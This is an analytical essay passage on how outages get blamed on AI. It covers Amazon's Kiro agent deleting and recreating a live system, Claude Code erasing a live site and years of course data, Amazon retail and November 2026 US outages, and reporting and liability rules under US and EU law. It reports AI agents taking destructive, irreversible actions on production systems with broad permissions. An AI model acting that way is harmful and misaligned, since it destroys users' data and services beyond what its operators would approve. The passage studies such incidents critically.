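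Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, cites an analysis of 470 proposed code changes in which those written by AI had about 1.7 times as many issues as those written by humans. CodeRabbit, a code-review firm with an interest in the result, did the analysis. It covers flaws in code, not what agents do to live systems.

An AI tool could also raise the risk through the way people use it. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve problems without human intervention. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that the tools reportedly had operator-level permissions and no mandatory peer review. If an engineer would have hesitated before deleting a live environment, or asked a colleague, then letting the agent decide removed a check that the permission settings did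 not provide. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access. This change is consistent with either explanation, since a reviewer could stop a person's mistake as well as an agent's.

The two sides also disagreed about a second incident. Amazon called the claim that another event had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the denial was about where it happened. News reports also dated the outages differently. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, put both in December, while GeekWire's summary put them "in recent months".

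Nolan describes a similar accident that caused no such argument. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was updating a website with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, when the agent erased the live site and a database holding years of course data. Because of a set-up mistake on a new laptop, the automation had misidentified what was safe to delete. Grigorev blamed himself for relying too much on the agent and for removing checks that should have prevented the deletion. Here too, a human configuration error had combined with an agent's deletion, but Grigorev had no product to defend and could acknowledge both.

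### One incident or a trend?

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's retail website had four severe failures in one week in early March 2026. The longest locked shoppers out of checkout and account pages for six hours. An internal document for a meeting about the outages at first cited "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter. Someone deleted the reference before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions.

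Amazon again published a correction, writing that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools and that none had involved AI-written code. It described the cause of that one incident as "unrelated to AI", although an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

The internal document and Amazon's statement could both be accurate, because much of the conflict between them comes from counting different things. The document covered months, whereas the statement covered outages from about a week. An "AI-assisted change" can also include code that an engineer wrote on an AI's advice, so a denial about AI-written code does not contradict a report of AI-assisted changes.

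The claim that the wiki incident had nothing to do with AI is harder to accept. If the engineer had gone straight to the wiki, the old page might have led to the same mistake and the same outage. But the engineer might also have noticed the page's date, which a confident summary can hide. Even if the outage would have happened anyway, the bad advice reached the engineer through the tool, much as Suzy's rock broke the bottle although Billy's would have broken it too. Amazon's other point, that its systems let the error spread further than it should have, explains the size of the outage but not how it began.

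The word "trend" is also a problem, because incidents can follow AI-assisted changes by chance. If half of all changes to the website were AI-assisted and AI added no risk, two of four incidents would follow an AI-assisted change on average, and the chance of at least one would be 94%. One such incident in a week is therefore no sign that AI is dangerous. Even a long list of them would not show that without a count of the AI-assisted changes that broke nothing. David Loker, CodeRabbit's vice-president of AI, told Nolan that companies can easily measure how much more code they produce, but not "the causality of what happens after".

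The deleted reference is also inconclusive, because somebody may have removed it after checking the incidents and finding the claim wrong, or to avoid embarrassment. Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge, wrote to staff that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established. This is good evidence that Amazon saw a risk, but not that the risk caused these failures. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* presents the week as a reminder that even large organisations can stumble when they deploy AI, but on Amazon's account only one of the outages supports that lesson.

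### A week of failures in November

American institutions had a series of failures between 11 and 17 November 2026. The table lists the explanations that were public within about two weeks, as reported in Walker's *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (2026), Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026), and ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026).

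| Date | What failed | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 11–12 November | Microsoft 365, including Outlook and Teams | An undetected bug, more traffic and reduced server capacity |
| 13 November | Air traffic communications and radar feeds | A flood of network data that destabilised old equipment |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase's banking services | A software bug |
| 16 November | United Airlines departures | A technology problem |
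| By 17 November | Apple's systems | An internal update |
| By 17 November | A National Security Agency system | Security patching |

The failure on 13 November did the most visible damage. Hanson (2026) reports in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* that it spread across 17 of the 22 main Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) control centres and that flights did not resume until 8:15 p.m. Airlines cancelled some 12,000 flights that day, according to Edwards in *DHS Says AI Could Be Responsible For Outages*.

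Three days later, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin offered a single explanation for the incidents on television. "I believe that it's the SI," he said, using the administration's term for AI, "super intelligence". The idea, which came from a technology industry contact he would not name, was that programs that write and repair their own code change things faster than older systems can cope with. In the same interview, Mullin called the incidents "all individually unrelated".

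Those two remarks can both be true. Separate outages may share a type of cause without being connected, but each outage then needs its own evidence, and Mullin gave none. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet* that the FAA, Microsoft and Chase all gave explanations that did not involve AI, so "admit" is a strange word for the headline. Microsoft explicitly ruled out AI agents and traced its bug to July.

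Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor and a critic of the AI industry, told Lichtenberg that he shared the intuition of Mullin's contact and doubted that the companies were being fully candid. His doubt is reasonable, because a company whose agent had broken its service would have a motive to describe the failure as a software bug. A statement that doesn't mention AI is therefore only weak evidence that AI played no part, but it is not evidence that AI was involved.

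The clustering looked suspicious to many people. Walker reports that Downdetector, a website that collects complaints about outages, received nearly six million US reports in the seven days to 16 November, the most in any week for a year. But it had recorded only three major outages over the previous 30 days, compared with the usual five. The number of complaints reflects how many people an outage affected rather than the number of separate failures.

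Three outages in a week are also less remarkable than they seem. Three major outages scattered at random over 30 days would all fall within seven days of each other about 14% of the time. Over 12 months with three outages each, the chance of at least one such cluster is about 83%. This calculation assumes that outages are independent and cannot rule out a shared cause, but the timing alone is no reason to look for one.

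More evidence about the grounded flights came later. On 30 November, L3Harris (2026), the contractor that runs the FAA's network, said that two types of router were incompatible and that a recent switch from copper to fibre on one circuit had made the problem worse. The routers then flooded the network with messages. The next day, FAA chief Bryan Bedford told Congress that the preliminary root cause was the "bad installation" of a new router. ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026) reports that a fault in the main fibre line had stopped the router from configuring itself properly.

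These accounts differ in much the same way as the two accounts of Kiro. L3Harris stressed a flaw that the router's manufacturer should fix, while Bedford stressed the work of whoever installed it. The flaw and the installation work could both have been necessary for the failure. Neither account mentions AI, and a flood of messages between badly matched routers can be explained without it. That explanation took 17 days to appear, while Mullin's took three.

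### Patches for flaws that AI found

AI may have contributed indirectly to some of the November outages. AI tools now find security flaws quickly, so organisations rush to install patches, and a hurried patch can break something. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that the director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to such patching.

In that case, the AI could pass the but-for test. Without its discovery, engineers would not have installed the patch that week, and the system would not have failed when it did. But this is a very different claim from Mullin's, because it could be true even if the AI never touched the system that broke. Leaving the flaw unpatched might also have led to something worse, so the outage could be a downside of a security improvement.

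It is unclear how many of the outages fit this explanation. The ABC News headline attributes the outages to the push to fix vulnerabilities, but Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told the House only that they were separate and involved "maintenance and technical changes", which covers much more than security patches. Microsoft's bug had been there since July, and the FAA was replacing old copper wire. Chase reported a bug, which an FBI official traced to a software release that morning, and Apple mentioned an update, but neither public explanation shows that an AI-found flaw prompted the change. Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, told ABC News that no one had "fully explained anything".

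An investigator could test this causal route by comparing failures after emergency patches with failures after routine ones on similar systems. The number of patches also matters. If AI doubled it, outages from patching would double even if each patch was as safe as before.

### What three rules require

Legislators and regulators have had to decide how strong a link between an AI and a harm must be before somebody has to act. The table compares three rules.

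| Rule | Link required | What follows | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| US crash-reporting order | The system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash | A report | Since 2021; amended from June 2025 |
| Article 73 of the EU AI Act | A causal link, or its reasonable likelihood | A report and an investigation | High-risk duties from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | A causal link, which courts must sometimes presume | Compensation | Products put on the market after 9 December 2026 |

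The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration requires companies to report certain crashes if an automated driving system, or a driver-assistance system that controls both steering and speed, was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. For driver assistance, the crash must also be serious, such as one that kills someone or sets off an airbag. The company does not have to decide whether the system contributed, so a report does not establish a cause.

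The 30-second window ensures that a crash is still counted when the system hands back control a second before impact, and it adds few coincidences. If a system has no effect on crashes and is on for half of all driving time, in random spells that average ten minutes, with gaps of the same average length, it would be on at the moment of impact in 50% of crashes. It would be on at some point in the 30 seconds before impact in about 52%. Most of the coincidences come from how much people use the system. A manufacturer may have more reports than its rivals simply because it has more cars on the road, so any conclusion about safety requires comparing crashes per mile on similar roads.

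Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a provider of a high-risk AI system must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link", and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days for a death, which the provider must report as soon as it suspects a link. The provider may send an incomplete report first. It must also investigate, but before informing the authorities it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This last rule is particularly useful because a well-meant repair can make it impossible to replay the failure.

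The weakness is that providers judge the likelihood themselves. A provider that sincerely regards an outage as "user error, not AI error" may conclude that it has nothing to report. The Act's definition of a serious incident makes that conclusion harder to reach, because it includes harm to which an AI system leads "directly or indirectly", so a human mistake does not necessarily break the causal link. The Kiro outage would almost certainly have fallen outside Article 73 anyway, because it affected a cost-tracking tool in mainland China and a general coding assistant is not normally a high-risk system. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

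The Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product, deals with compensation. An injured person must normally prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it. The court must presume the causal link in two situations:

- The claimant has proved the defect, and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with it.
- Even after the defendant has disclosed evidence, the claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving the link, especially because of technical complexity, but shows that the link is likely.

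The defendant can rebut either presumption. The first infers the cause from the type of damage, much as a doctor infers a disease from a typical symptom, and it can fail when something else produces the same damage. If "likely" means more than an even chance, the second changes little in countries where civil courts already decide on the balance of probabilities, but a great deal where they demand near-certainty.

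Only individuals can claim under the directive. They can claim for injury, damage to property or loss of data, but not for property used exclusively for work or data used for professional purposes. A shop that lost sales during an outage would need another legal basis for its claim, such as its contract with the supplier.

### What each error costs

These standards differ partly because they lead to different things. Let p be the probability that the AI caused an incident, F the cost of blaming it falsely and M the cost of missing a real cause. Blaming the AI has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, while not blaming it has an expected cost of pM. Blame is the cheaper choice when:

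p > F/(F + M)

If a needless investigation costs a company £1,000 and a missed cause leads to another outage costing £49,000, the company should investigate whenever the probability that the agent caused the incident exceeds 2%. If wrongly withdrawing the agent would waste £49,000 of useful work, the threshold for withdrawal is 50%. In the earlier example, if an agent acts once every ten minutes and acted within five minutes of a failure, the probability that it caused the failure could be 22%, which is enough to justify investigating the agent but not withdrawing it.

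The next table applies the same costs to 1,000 incidents, of which an agent caused 100. The low bar flags incidents that happened soon after one of the agent's actions, and the high bar requires direct evidence of an effect. The detection rates are invented.

| | Low bar | High bar |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents correctly blamed on the agent | 95 | 40 |
| Incidents falsely blamed on it | 360 | 9 |
| Real causes missed | 5 | 60 |
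| Share of accusations that are right | 21% | 82% |
| Cost of errors if blame leads to an investigation | £0.6 million | £2.9 million |
| Cost of errors if blame leads to withdrawal | £17.9 million | £3.4 million |

The low bar does much less harm than the high bar when used to decide what to investigate, but much more when used to decide what to withdraw. Problems arise when people mistake the results of one for those of the other. A newspaper that described all 455 incidents flagged by the low bar as "caused by AI" would be wrong about 360 of them. A company that announced only the 40 incidents correctly identified by the high bar would leave out 60 others that AI caused.

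False blame can damage an agent's reputation and waste an investigation. It can also leave the real cause unfixed, because people tend to stop looking once they think they have found the cause. If the FAA had accepted Mullin's theory, it might have restricted AI coding tools and kept installing routers. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. If Kiro does delete live environments more often than engineers do, a company that records each case as user error will correct permissions one employee at a time and never learn how often Kiro does this.

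Companies also have more reason to resist some labels than others. GeekWire points out that Amazon sells agentic tools to its AWS customers, so stories about outages caused by AI are especially unwelcome. Requiring such a company to report that an agent was involved would be less demanding than requiring it to report that the agent was at fault. Under a rule modelled on the crash-reporting order, Amazon would have had to report the December outage whatever it believed about the cause, since it did not dispute that Kiro had been in use. The public would then have heard about the outage from Amazon soon afterwards rather than from four unnamed sources two months later.
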